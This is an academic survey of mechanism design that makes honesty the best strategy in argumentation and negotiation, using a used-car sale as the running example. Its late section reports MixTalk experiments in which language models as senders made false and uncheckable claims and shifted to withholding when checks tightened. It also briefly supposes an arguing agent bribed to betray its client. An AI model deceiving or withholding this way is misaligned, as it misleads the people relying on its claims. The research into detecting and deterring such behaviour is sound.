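Whether an agent can gain from dishonesty depends on how the arguments connect. An argument indirectly defeats another if an odd number of defeats leads from the first to the second, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. D is three defeats away from A, so it indirectly defeats A, while C is two defeats away and indirectly defends A.

Rahwan and colleagues first give an exact test. Let M be the set of arguments an agent has, f its focal argument, O whatever the other agents submit, and GE the grounded extension of the pooled arguments. The mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if, for every agent, every O and every alternative submission S,

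f ∉ GE(M ∪ O) implies f ∉ GE(S ∪ O).

If agents can only hide arguments, S is any subset of M. If they can also invent them, S is any set of possible arguments. In words, whenever honesty loses, everything else loses too. This is little more than the definition of a dominant strategy, and applying it means working through every combination of submissions. Rahwan and colleagues therefore add two conditions that a designer can check by looking at which arguments defeat which:

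- **No own defeater:** none of the agent's own arguments defeats its focal argument, directly or indirectly.
- **No missing defender:** no argument that the agent lacks defends its focal argument, directly or indirectly.

If agents can only hide arguments, the mechanism is strategy-proof when no agent has an own defeater. If they can also invent arguments, it is strategy-proof when every agent meets both conditions.

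The result for hiding follows from a lemma in the 2008 paper, which states that adding an argument to the pool can remove f from the grounded extension only if the new argument defeats f, directly or indirectly. If none of an agent's own arguments defeats f in either way, the agent can therefore start from f and add its other arguments one at a time without making its position worse.

For inventing, suppose that an agent is dishonest and wins. The judge builds the grounded extension in rounds, starting with the arguments that have no defeaters. Call an argument helpful if it is f itself or lies an even number of defeats away from f. Because the agent has no missing defender, it really has all the helpful arguments, so an honest submission would include them. An honest submission would also add no new defeater of a helpful argument, because such a defeater would lie an odd number of defeats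 away from f, and the agent has none of those. The judge would therefore still accept every helpful argument that it accepted in the first round. Only helpful arguments can defend a helpful argument, so the same reasoning applies to each later round, including the one in which the judge accepts f, and the agent would also have won by being honest.

The published proof instead works backwards from f to an argument that nothing defeats. There may be no such argument if two arguments defeat each other, but the reasoning by rounds also covers that case.

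An agent can fail a condition and still have no reason to be dishonest. Rahwan and colleagues show this by giving agent x another argument, α5, which defeats α3. Agent x then wins whether or not it submits α1, so it gains nothing by hiding α1.

The 2008 paper covers agents that want the judge to accept as many of their arguments as possible, like politicians who lose face whenever one of their arguments fails. Rahwan and Larson proved that such agents have no reason to hide anything if no agent's arguments defeat each other, directly or indirectly. They state that this condition is also necessary, but their proof relies on a single example. In it, agent x holds α1, α4 and a third argument, and α3 defeats both α4 and the third argument. By hiding α1, x gets two arguments accepted instead of one. Without the third argument, the judge accepts one of x's arguments whether or not x hides α1, so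 x gains nothing by hiding it, even though α1 still indirectly defeats α4.

### How often a real dispute meets the conditions

The car sale fails both conditions. The seller holds the invoice, which indirectly defeats its focal argument, and lacks the scratch story, which would defend that argument. The buyer also fails. The invoice would defend its focal argument, B, against the scratch story, so a buyer without the invoice could gain by forging one.

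Both parties would pass only if the buyer held the invoice and the seller had the scratch story without inventing it. Together, the two conditions mean that each agent already has every argument that could help it and none that could hurt it. A judge who knew that the conditions held, and knew which arguments defeat which, could list each agent's relevant arguments without asking. The theorem for inventing therefore applies mainly to disputes where the agents have little left to reveal.

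Ensuring that no defender is missing is especially hard in ordinary language, because most objections have many conceivable answers. Mismatched paint could come from a scratch, hail, vandalism, strong sun or a factory error. An honest seller will have at most one or two of these explanations, while a dishonest one can choose whichever the buyer is least able to refute.

A designer can get closer to the condition by restricting which arguments count. Suppose the platform considers only the seller's claim and entries in an official accident register, which neither party can alter or dispute. The seller then has nothing to hide or invent, because it does not control the register and no argument can defend its claim against an entry. But the garage in our example did the repair for cash, and the collision may never have reached any register, in which case the judge would accept the false claim.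 The restricted mechanism is strategy-proof because it ignores the invoice and the paint, the evidence that could have led to the right verdict.

### A verifier that catches every invention

In the results on hiding, an external verifier prevents agents from inventing arguments. It checks whether an agent could really have made a given argument, and expels any agent it catches making one up. Rahwan and Larson compare this to perjury in court, which at the least discredits everything else the witness said.

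The verifier amounts to a penalty with certain detection. In the deterrence condition, this means the recognition probability p is 1 and the false-accusation rate q is 0. Any penalty is then enough to deter lying, even one that only takes back the gain.

Expulsion deters lying much less if detection is uncertain. An agent with a focal argument cares only whether the judge accepts that argument. If the judge would reject it after an honest submission, expulsion leaves the agent no worse off. That agent would therefore do better to invent something, even if the verifier missed only one invention in a hundred.

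A real seller may have more to lose. Suppose an honest seller could make a sale for a benefit of 500, a lie would add 2,000, and expulsion would cancel the sale. Lying then yields (1 − p) × 2,500 on average, compared with 500 for honesty, so expulsion alone deters the lie if p is at least 0.8. The earlier figure of p = 0.2 is far too low.

The standard of proof also matters. Rahwan and colleagues informally describe the verifier as requiring some "plausible evidence", and give the example of a murder suspect who claims to have been abducted by aliens at the time of the crime. A verifier could easily reject that story, but the scratch in the car park is just as false and entirely ordinary, so a verifier that checks only for plausibility might accept it.

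The verifier does not prevent hiding, which Rahwan and Larson call "almost impossible to detect in practice". Their example is a witness who withholds evidence against the defendant because it would also damage the witness's own character. In the car sale, a perfect verifier would stop the seller from inventing the scratch, but if the former owner supplied that story, the seller would still win by hiding the invoice.

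A well-designed rule can limit the harm when speakers choose which evidence to show. *Logical mechanism design* (Rahwan and Larson, 2011) describes work by the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein on debates in which speakers cannot invent evidence. Each of five facts favours one of two outcomes, and in one version a single speaker may reveal only two of them. One rule they examine divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and the speaker wins only by showing two favourable facts from the same group.

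This helps, for example, if the speaker deserves to win when at least three of the five facts are favourable. Any three facts include two from the same group, so a deserving speaker can always win. An undeserving speaker can win only if exactly two facts are favourable and both are in the same group, which happens in 4 of the 32 possible combinations. If any two favourable facts were enough, an undeserving speaker could win in 10 combinations. A platform that has time to check only two of a seller's documents could use the same idea.

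### Judges who choose between rival positions

If two arguments defeat each other and nothing else is relevant, the grounded extension accepts neither, but some judges have to choose one. They can use preferred extensions. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that contains no conflict, defends all its members, and cannot be enlarged without losing one of those properties. Here, each of the two arguments forms a preferred extension of its own.

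Pan and colleagues studied whether such a judge can make honesty dominant. If no chain of defeats loops back on itself, the only preferred extension is the grounded extension, and the two conditions above carry over. If there are loops, the judge may have to choose between several preferred extensions. Pan and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can always do this without favouring particular agents or arguments, because when two arguments simply defeat each other, the two sides differ only in name. They therefore let the judge choose at random.

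The lottery gives agents new reasons to hide arguments. In one example, an agent holds its focal argument and one other, which does not defeat the focal argument even indirectly. If the agent submits both, one of the three preferred extensions contains the focal argument. If it hides the other argument, there are only two preferred extensions, and one contains the focal argument. If each extension is equally likely to be chosen, hiding raises the agent's chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2.

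Pan and colleagues could guarantee honesty under the lottery only when no chain of defeats, followed in either direction, connects an agent's focal argument to its other arguments. In that case, the other arguments don't affect whether the agent wins. The guarantee covers only lying by hiding arguments.

A lottery also rewards flat denial. Suppose the seller has no story about the paint and just insists that the doors match. This denial and the buyer's argument B defeat each other. One preferred extension contains B, and the other contains the denial and A. If the judge tosses a coin to choose between them, the seller gets the extra 2,000 half the time, so an undetected denial is worth 1,000 on average. Under the grounded extension it would be worth nothing, because the judge would accept neither the denial nor A.

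A judge who wants to accept more arguments than the grounded extension allows can use the ideal extension instead of the lottery. The ideal extension is the largest set of arguments that defends all its members and lies within every preferred extension. There is always exactly one. Pan and colleagues prove that the two conditions that are sufficient for the grounded extension are also sufficient for the ideal extension. They suggest that having a single answer may matter for honesty.

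Under cautious rules, a party that wants only to block a claim can still gain from lying. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, call a dispute asymmetric when the proponent has to establish the claim and the opponent only has to prevent this, as in a criminal trial. A buyer who wants a sound car at a lower price could invent an argument that creates a stand-off with the seller's honest claim, and a cautious judge would then not accept the claim. The theorems on focal arguments do not cover this buyer, because they assume that an agent gains only when the judge accepts one of its own arguments.

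### Changing what agents want

So far the agents' aims have been fixed. Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni instead looked for aims and payments that would make honesty the best choice whatever the structure of the arguments. In early work on persuasion dialogues, they proved that a "truthful" and "thorough" strategy is dominant under specific conditions. A thorough speaker discloses everything it has that is relevant to the claim.

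The assumptions about what agents want do much of the work in such proofs. Fan and Toni, in *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry*, extended the approach to dialogues in which agents try to pass on or pool knowledge. In an inquiry, an agent's utility is

−(relevant items it has that nobody discloses) − (items that either agent discloses and it does not have).

The second count includes items that the other agent truthfully contributes, so an honest agent may score below zero. But whatever the other agent discloses, an agent cannot raise its score by withholding relevant items or inventing new ones. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy almost by definition. The score reasonably describes the aims of colleagues trying to find something out together, but not those of a seller who only wants to raise the price.

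A designer could try to give the seller similar preferences by charging a fee k for every item withheld or invented. If the platform caught every case, a seller that hid the invoice and invented the scratch would pay 2k, so k would have to be at least 1,000 to cancel a gain of 2,000. If the former owner supplied the scratch story, the seller would only have hidden the invoice, and k would have to be at least 2,000. To charge this fee, the platform would have to detect hidden arguments as well as invented ones.

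In *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2016) proposed rewarding honest objections. Two agents with private payoffs hold a dialogue to test whether a joint plan is the best one for both of them. In their example, a husband buys meat or fish for a dinner party and his wife buys red or white wine. Meat with red wine is worth 2 to him and 1 to her, fish with white wine is worth 1 to him and 2 to her, and the other combinations are worth nothing to either. A test of fish with white wine fails if the husband discloses that he prefers meat with red. If a failed test leaves him with nothing, he does better to keep quiet and get a payoff of 1.

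Fan and Toni's solution is to give each agent an honesty reward, equal to its second-highest payoff, when a test fails. The husband's possible payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, so his reward is 1. He now gets 1 whether he discloses his objection or hides it, so he has no reason to hide it. When the plan being tested is his favourite, inventing an objection would get him 1 instead of 2. Fan and Toni prove that honesty is dominant with this reward but not with any smaller one.

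The idea comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder cannot change the price it pays. The honesty reward, however, depends on the agent's own payoffs, which are private in the model. A designer who does not know them would have to ask the agents, who would have a reason to exaggerate.

The reward can also be expensive. No plan for the dinner party is the favourite of both husband and wife, so testing all four would produce four failures and cost the designer 8 in rewards, while the best plan is worth only 3 to the couple.

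The platform could pay a similar reward to sellers that admit a collision. If a caught liar only has to return the gain, lying earns 1,600 on average at p = 0.2, so the reward would have to be at least that much. Owners of sound cars would not invent a collision to collect it, because that would lower the price by 2,000. But the platform would pay 1,600 for every damaged car whose seller told the truth.

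### Commission, hourly fees and not looking

A designer may also be able to remove the speaker's focal argument. In Caminada's example, the focal argument of a financial adviser paid on commission is that the client should buy whichever product pays the adviser most. Commission rewards lying or, as Caminada thinks more likely, misleading the client with true statements. An hourly fee removes the focal argument, but the adviser still wants to seem knowledgeable.

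An adviser paid by the hour resembles the agents in Rahwan and Larson's 2008 paper, which want the judge to accept as many of their arguments as possible. Such an adviser has no reason to conceal the truth if they know it, but has a reason to bullshit if they do not.

The mechanisms described above would not detect this bullshit, because they take each agent's set of arguments as given. An adviser who knows one plausible argument for a product and has not looked for objections can submit everything they have and count as honest. A seller agent whose owner never lets it see the paperwork has no invoice to hide, so if it submits A and the former owner submits C, it wins without breaking any rule. Rules that reward full disclosure can therefore give agents a reason not to find things out.

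Caminada suggests that clients test an adviser on a small part of the subject that they know well. The adviser's best response is to be careful only about what clients are likely to know. Caminada cites a magazine on international politics that attributed "may you live in interesting times" to the Chinese, who have no such saying. Most of its readers were Westerners, so the mistake was unlikely to lose it subscribers, and it would not have risked the same mistake about an English saying. A platform that tests seller agents on their knowledge of a car would also need questions that the agents cannot predict.

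### Whether manipulation is too hard to compute

An agent that could gain from dishonesty still has to find a dishonest move that works. Voting theorists have shown that an election can be possible to manipulate even when working out how is very hard to compute. Rahwan and Larson (2011) ask whether the same difficulty could keep agents truthful when they reason from pooled information, but leave the question open.

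Governatori and colleagues study a game in which two players take turns adding private arguments to a common pool. A player has to find a set of its arguments that turns the verdict in its favour. With n private arguments there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, or about a million for 20 arguments. They prove that finding a winning move can be computationally hard, including when the judge uses the grounded extension. Fan and Toni cite a proof that finding the most suitable move in such a dialogue is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

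If all agents submit their arguments at once, this difficulty favours honesty, because submitting everything requires no search. When players take turns, an honest player may have to do the same search. Governatori and colleagues give an example in which a proponent wants to establish b, and everyone knows the facts a, d and f. The proponent can argue directly from a to b, or from d to c and then from c to b. The opponent can argue from c to e, and from e and f to not-b. The proponent wins by using only the direct argument, because the opponent then cannot establish e. Disclosing the longer argument as well would give the opponent the c needed to argue for not-b. In a second version, the proponent wins only by disclosing everything.

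Hardness is nevertheless a weak deterrent. The proofs concern the worst cases, but a dispute over a used car may involve only five or ten arguments, which a computer can search instantly. A liar also needs only a move that works, not the best one. Using a 2004 model, Sklar, Parsons and Davies also found that inventing reasons for a falsehood is in general no harder than finding an acceptable argument for a truth.

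A liar may be at greater risk from not knowing what the other party knows. In another example from Governatori and colleagues, investigators find a murder suspect's ID card near the scene, and the suspect says that someone had stolen it. When they add that only the suspect was near the scene, the suspect claims to have been at a certain facility. But nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the alibi contradicts the claim that the card was stolen. A suspect who did not know this entry rule could not have foreseen the contradiction, even with unlimited computing power.

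The lie comes to light only because the investigators make the claim that draws out the alibi. Governatori and colleagues point out that the lie would have gone undetected if the suspect had bribed the other side's representative to leave that claim out. A software agent that argues for a buyer could betray its client in the same way. The researchers examine audits as a safeguard, as well as rules that the designer deliberately chooses to make corrupt play computationally hard.

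## Penalties tied to evidence and verification

Rahwan and Larson's verifier catches every invented argument, but a real platform has to rely on whatever documents people hold and the few checks it can run. It can still penalise a speaker when evidence refutes a claim or the claim fails a check, but how well this works depends largely on who has the evidence.

### Lies sorted by who can refute them

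Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, designed a mechanism for cases where at least two participants know the true state of affairs and the designer does not. Each participant makes one claim about that state and submits evidence. They define a piece of evidence as the set of states in which the participant could have produced it, so it refutes every other state. For example, the garage's invoice could exist only if the car had crashed, so it refutes the claim that the car never crashed.

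The buyer agent cannot be the second participant, because it knows nothing about the car's past. Suppose the platform instead questions the garage that fitted the new door. The seller's denial of the collision can then be any of three kinds of lie, depending on which documents exist:

- **Other-refutable:** the garage kept a copy of the invoice, so someone other than the seller can refute the denial.
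- **Self-refutable:** only the seller has the invoice.
- **Nonrefutable:** the invoice is lost, and nobody has anything else that refutes the denial.

The platform lists the car according to the seller's claim and applies four charges. Their size depends on the number of participants and on the most that any of them could gain or lose from the decision. The table uses two participants and sets the limit on gain or loss at 2,500, which is above the seller's gain of 2,000.

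| Charge | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | a participant whose claim the other's evidence refutes, paid to the other | 12,500 |
| Missing support | a participant whose claim implies evidence that someone has not submitted | 5,000 |
| Disagreement | a participant whose own claim and the other's claim imply that it holds different evidence | 2,500 |
| Incomplete evidence | each participant, whenever any claim lacks support | up to 2,500, and less the more states its evidence rules out |

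The refutation charge deters the other-refutable lie. The garage earns 12,500 by submitting its copy, so the seller can expect the garage to submit it. Admitting the collision saves the seller that sum. In the worst case, the admission lowers the price by 2,000 and exposes the seller to 10,000 in other charges, which still leaves the seller 500 better off.

If the denial is nonrefutable, the designer has to look for evidence that would exist if the denial were true. Suppose the manufacturer gives a certificate of original bodywork to every car that has never crashed and to no others. A seller that falsely denies the collision cannot submit the certificate and pays 5,000 for missing support, while a seller that admits it needs no certificate. Even if the garage backs the denial and an honest seller has to pay 2,500 for disagreeing with the garage, admitting the collision leaves the seller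 500 better off than lying.

The self-refutable lie is harder to handle because the mechanism has to get the invoice from the liar. The garage will not back the denial, since the seller could then submit the invoice and collect 12,500 from the garage. If the garage reports the collision, its claim implies that the seller has an invoice. As long as the seller hides the invoice, the garage's claim lacks support and the seller pays 2,500 for incomplete evidence. Submitting the invoice ends that charge without changing the listing. But the seller's denial still implies that the seller has no invoice, which contradicts the garage's claim, so the seller pays 2,500 for disagreement. Admitting the collision avoids this charge and costs the seller only 2,000.

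Banerjee and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, including those in which participants randomise, everyone tells the truth, submits all their evidence and pays nothing.

The designer needs to know which documents each participant would have in each possible state, and an upper limit on what the decision is worth to them. If documents are costly to produce, the designer also needs an upper limit on that cost. The designer does not need to know what the participants want. Participants must be able to submit all their evidence at once, and the evidence must be genuine, because the model assumes that no evidence can refute the truth. For example, a seller that can forge the certificate avoids the charge for missing support.

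The evidence must also differ between any two states that the designer wants to treat differently. If the invoice is lost and no certificate exists, crashed and undamaged cars come with the same documents. Their sellers also want the same thing, so no mechanism can separate them, however large the penalty.

A charge of 12,500 may be more than a seller can pay. With at least three participants, Banerjee and colleagues can make the charges as small as they like with a lottery that splits the decision into many small parts. Each part is worth so little that a small charge on the first participant to depart from the agreed account is enough to deter lying. The proofs cover only one participant changing its behaviour at a time, so they do not rule out the seller bribing the garage.

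### Checking only part of a claim

Often only the seller knows the car's history, and the buyer has to investigate. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a listener who can check only one of two facts before accepting or rejecting a speaker's request. One example is an employer who has time to interview only one of a job applicant's two previous employers. A speaker caught lying loses nothing except the chance of acceptance, so the listener should expect lies. The problem is to find the rule that leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

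Suppose a car's bodywork and engine each have a score from 1 to 5, with all 25 combinations equally likely. The buyer wants the car only if the two scores add up to at least 7, as they do in ten of the combinations. The seller knows both scores, and the mechanic has time to check one. The next table compares four rules.

| Rule | Bad cars accepted | Good cars rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
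| Always check the bodywork and accept a score of 4 or 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Let the seller choose the check and accept a score of 4 or 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Let the seller choose the check and accept only a 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ask for both scores, check one at random and accept if it is correct | 7 on average | 0 | 7 on average |

The third rule is the best possible. It accepts two bad cars, (5, 1) and (1, 5), and rejects three good ones, (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), where the first number in each pair is the bodywork score.

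To prove that no rule can do better, Glazer and Rubinstein look at groups of three cars, such as (4, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Only the first is worth buying. If its seller can get it accepted after a bodywork check, the seller of the (4, 1) car can make the same claim and pass the same check. If the mechanic checks the engine instead, the seller of the (1, 4) car can do the same. The chances of a wrong decision on the three cars therefore add up to at least one. The 25 combinations contain five such groups with no car in common, so every rule makes at least five errors on average.

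Random checks lead to fewer errors than fixed rules in some cases where one fact alone is uninformative. In one example, a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. If each testimony can take ten values, a judge who chooses the witness by tossing a coin makes 5 errors in 100 cases on average, compared with 9 under the best rule without randomness. If the lawyer instead had to show that the two testimonies agreed, the judge could do no better, even with random checks, than to reject every such claim without investigating.

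Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, when there are two facts, the listener never needs to randomise with anything more complicated than a fair coin. The best rule is wrong at most a third of the time.

Penalties can change which rule is best. In the car example, all seven errors under random checks come from sellers who misstate one score and have a 50% chance of passing. By the deterrence condition, a penalty as large as the value of a sale would stop them, so random checks would produce no errors. The rule that requires a 5 would still reject three good cars, because their sellers cannot show a 5.

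In later work, Glazer and Rubinstein considered speakers who are limited in how they construct lies. The listener publishes rules that an acceptable account must satisfy, and the speaker starts from the truth and changes only the details that the rules prompt it to change. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, rework this model so that the limits on lying can also come from what the listener already knows, and extend it to longer exchanges and to speakers who hide their goals. The title refers to an Assyrian king whose annals described small raids as conquests. A historian can ask what the king must at least have done to make such a claim. Similarly, a buyer who hears about a scratch in a car park might conclude that something happened to the door.

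### Checks after the decision

A platform may learn the truth only after it has acted. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) analyses a contest for a single prize, such as a grant or a job. Each candidate knows its own value to the organiser. The organiser awards the prize based on the candidates' reports, then learns the winner's true value and can take back a fraction c of what the winner gained. This fraction can also reflect the chance that the organiser learns the true value.

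Suppose a platform has one featured place on its front page and wants to give it to the best car. If it chooses the car with the highest reported quality, sellers of poor cars have almost no chance of winning honestly, so they claim the highest possible quality even though they will lose part of the prize. Sellers of better cars then have to do the same, and the platform ends up choosing at random.

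To keep reports honest, the platform has to give poor cars a reasonable chance. If g(x) is the chance of winning after reporting quality x, and b is the highest possible quality, the rule must satisfy

g(x) ≥ (1 − c)g(b) for every x.

For example, suppose there are three sellers, quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and c is 0.75. Under the best rule, the platform asks each seller whether its car's quality is above 2/3. It puts every car reported above this threshold on a shortlist, and gives each of the others about a 7% chance of joining it. It then draws a winner from the shortlist, or from all three cars if the shortlist is empty. A car above the threshold wins two times in three, and a car below it one time in six. A seller that falsely claims to be above the threshold also wins two times in three, but keeps only a quarter of the prize, so it gains nothing by lying.

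The average quality of the featured car is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a random draw and 0.75 if the platform could see quality directly. With ten sellers, a platform that could see quality would get 0.91, but one relying on reports would still get 0.67. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that beyond a certain number of candidates, adding more never helps the organiser.

In the ordinary sale, this condition gives the same threshold of 0.8 as expulsion did. At c = 0.75, a lie is worth 625 on average, compared with 500 for honesty, so the platform could make up the difference by paying 125 to each seller that admits a collision.

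Checking before the award avoids much of this problem. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider an organiser who can pay to check a candidate before awarding a prize. Under the best rule, one favoured candidate wins without a check if all the others report values below a threshold. Otherwise the organiser checks the candidate with the highest report and gives that candidate the prize only if the report is true.

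### Agreements that leave the problem with the liar

Some agreements discourage lying even when no one verifies what the agents say. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied software agents that declare their goals and then agree on how to share the work. An agent that seems to have little to do will accept only a small share, so agents have a reason to understate their tasks.

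Suppose two postmen pool their letters and divide the deliveries. One could hide a letter to make his round look shorter, but he would then have to deliver it himself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give this as the main reason why hiding tasks does not benefit an agent when doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately.

The protection can fail if other agents might achieve the hidden goal by accident. In one example, two agents each want to rearrange some blocks, and each would need 8 operations to do it alone. Together they can achieve both goals in 8 operations, so honest agents do 4 each on average and save 4. If one agent pretends to want a simpler arrangement that would take it only 2 operations alone, it does 2 operations and the other agent does 6. The only arrangement that satisfies both declared goals also satisfies the liar's real goal, so the liar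 saves 6. This lie works under all the forms of agreement that Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider.

The buyer of a used car usually bears the cost of hidden damage, but a warranty can shift that cost back to the seller. Suppose a seller that denies a collision has to pay for later repairs to the bodywork. The lie adds 2,000 to the price, so it is no longer profitable once the seller expects at least 2,000 in extra repair bills. The warranty applies even without proof that the seller knew about the damage. However, it also makes honest sellers of undamaged cars bear the risk of ordinary repairs.

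Agents can also lie about how much a deal is worth to them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict mechanism, which ends the negotiation if both agents declare a value too low to justify acting alone, with a tolerant one, which lets it continue. The strict mechanism discourages agents from understating their values too far, but it also prevents useful deals when both values really are low.

### When the best rule depends on a lie

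The revelation principle lets a designer consider only truthful mechanisms, but it assumes that every agent can make every report at no cost. Kephart (2017) explains in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* that the principle can fail when some false reports are costly or impossible.

Suppose a platform wants to give a quality badge to cars in excellent or good condition, but not to cars in poor condition. The badge is worth 1,000 to any seller. Faking the documents to move a car up one grade costs 600, and presenting a poor car as excellent costs 1,500. The platform could try two rules:

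- It gives the badge to cars reported as excellent or good. Sellers of poor cars then report them as good and gain 400.
- It gives the badge only to cars reported as excellent. Sellers of good cars then report them as excellent and gain 400. Sellers of poor cars would lose 500 by doing the same, so they don't.

Only the second rule gives the badge to the right cars, and it does so because sellers of good cars lie. In the usual proof, the platform would remove their need to lie by giving them the badge when they honestly report a good car. But a seller of a poor car would then have to fake only one grade, instead of two, to get the badge.

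The platform can restore honesty if it can charge a fee, such as 500 for a badge on a car reported as good. The seller of a good car then keeps 500 by being honest, compared with 400 by claiming that the car is excellent. The seller of a poor car would spend 1,100 to get a badge worth 1,000. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) gives a similar result for a designer who approves or rejects people based on their reports. With a restricted set of payments, any rule that distinguishes between reports leads people to inflate them. Adding a charge for approval makes honest reporting optimal.

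Kephart and Conitzer (2021) give conditions under which a designer can still consider only truthful mechanisms when misreporting is costly. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that Roger Myerson's more general version of this idea, the revelation principle, remains valid. In that version, agents report their types privately and the mechanism then recommends what they should do. It could recommend presenting a good car as excellent, so the public statement may still be false.

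In *Persuading a Credible Agent*, Gan, Ghosh and Teh (2024) study an agent that must act in line with the preferences it reports, even if they are not its own. They show that the best truthful mechanism can be arbitrarily worse for the designer than the best mechanism overall. A designer who cares only about which cars get the badge can therefore accept some lies, but one who wants buyers to be able to rely on what sellers say has to find a fee or some other way to make honesty the sellers' best choice.

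### Language models that mix checkable and uncheckable claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models in a game called MixTalk. In the used-car version, a sender knows 12 or 24 attributes of a car, each with a value from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of them, such as how complete the service record is, but not the others, such as how gently the owner drove. The sender chooses which attributes to describe and what values to claim, and pays a cost for each claim. The receiver then makes a few paid checks and estimates all the attributes. It scores higher for accurate estimates and lower for expensive checks.

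The sender benefits from accurate estimates of some attributes and high estimates of others. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts any of its claims, it loses its whole reward for persuasion but still bears the cost of its claims. In the 12-attribute game, the receiver can make between two and four checks. If it spread them evenly over the six checkable attributes, it would have between a one-third and two-thirds chance of checking any one false claim. Some checks are also unreliable and cannot trigger the penalty.

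Five models from 2025 played both roles in 30 versions of the game, which also covered job applications and insurance claims. Each pair of models played 90 rounds at each size. The table shows how the models behaved as senders in the 12-attribute game. Omission is the share of attributes the sender left out, weighted by importance. The next two columns measure how far the sender's claims were from the truth.

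| Model | Omission | False checkable claims | False uncheckable claims | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Senders still made false checkable claims despite the penalty, but these claims did not reliably raise their scores. GPT-5-mini made far fewer than Grok and scored the same. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims and still scored higher than Gemini. The models differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate the effect of lying. With 24 attributes, receivers caught Kimi's false claims more often, and Grok overtook Kimi.

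Mahmud and colleagues tested checks more directly by changing the rules for one pair, Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, Grok's false claims increased sharply. When the receiver could see the true value of every attribute Grok mentioned, false claims about checkable attributes largely disappeared, but Grok left out more unfavourable ones. Penalties for false statements can therefore push a sender towards withholding, as Sakama and colleagues' ranking of dishonest options would suggest. The instructions told senders to maximise their score and to offer plausible excuses for omissions, so the results show how models lie when they have a reason to and don't measure how often they would lie unprompted.

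Checking more did not necessarily help receivers. In the 12-attribute game, GPT-4.1-mini spent at least twice as much on checks as the other models but estimated the attributes about as accurately. Its average score as a receiver was −0.20, while the others scored between 0.36 and 0.56.

Mahmud and colleagues then gave Grok, as a receiver, a suggested spending limit and statistics on which claims the most successful receivers had checked. Its score rose by 6.5% in the 24-attribute game, mainly because it spent less on checks, but by only 0.8% in the 12-attribute game.

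## How a lie comes to be recognised, and how to estimate the chance

In MixTalk, a failed check triggers the penalty automatically. In an ordinary dialogue, the speaker faces a penalty for a lie only if the hearer has or finds evidence against the claim, challenges the speaker with it, and convinces a judge that the speaker lied and did not just make a mistake. The recognition probability p is the product of the chances of these three steps.

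| Step | Chance in the car sale | Who can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has or finds evidence against the denial | 0.4 | The buyer knows what it has; the seller and the platform have to guess |
| A buyer with evidence challenges the denial | 0.8 | The buyer's designer; the platform sees the challenges but not the evidence that buyers keep to themselves |
| The judge finds that the seller lied | 0.625 | The platform has the verdicts, but does not know how many of the accused sellers really lied |

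Multiplying the three estimates gives p = 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.2. p cannot exceed the smallest factor. Even if every buyer with evidence complained and judges recognised every lie that reached them, p would be only 0.4, because six buyers in ten have no evidence. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if each could be wrong by a fifth in either direction, p could lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.35, and the penalty needed to deter the lie anywhere from about 17,500 down to 3,800.

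An honest seller can be condemned through the same steps, since a buyer may mistake an old respray for crash repair, complain, and persuade the judge. If buyers who see something suspicious complain equally often whether or not the seller lied, the 0.8 chance of a complaint is also a factor in q, the false-accusation rate. Raising that chance to 1, perhaps by making complaints free, raises p to 0.25 and q from 0.05 to 0.0625. Judges still condemn liars four times as often as honest sellers, but the higher p makes a penalty of exactly 8,000 just workable, whereas no penalty was workable before. Honest sellers break even at that penalty.

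### Challenging a claim during the dialogue

Sakama's *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012) models debates in which players may make false or inaccurate claims to win, and considers how an opponent can detect these claims. His *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (2013) then expresses the game in rules that a computer can run. Each player has a private store of the rules and facts it believes, and a second store for what the opponent has said. The players take turns, each claim must defeat the previous one, and a player with no reply loses.

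In Sakama's example, a prosecutor argues that a suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defence objects that it was too dark for the witness to see. The prosecutor has no honest reply left and claims that a light in the victim's apartment lit the scene, knowing that the light was broken. The defence can keep insisting that it was dark, but it cannot show that the prosecutor is being dishonest, because only the prosecutor knows about the broken light.

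In Sakama's ranking, a player should prefer honest claims, then claims that fit some but not all readings of its beliefs, then claims that it has no grounds to believe but that do not contradict its beliefs, and finally claims that do contradict them. The apartment light belongs in the third group. Following this order probably makes lies harder to detect, because a claim that is compatible with the speaker's real beliefs is less likely to contradict true things the speaker says later.

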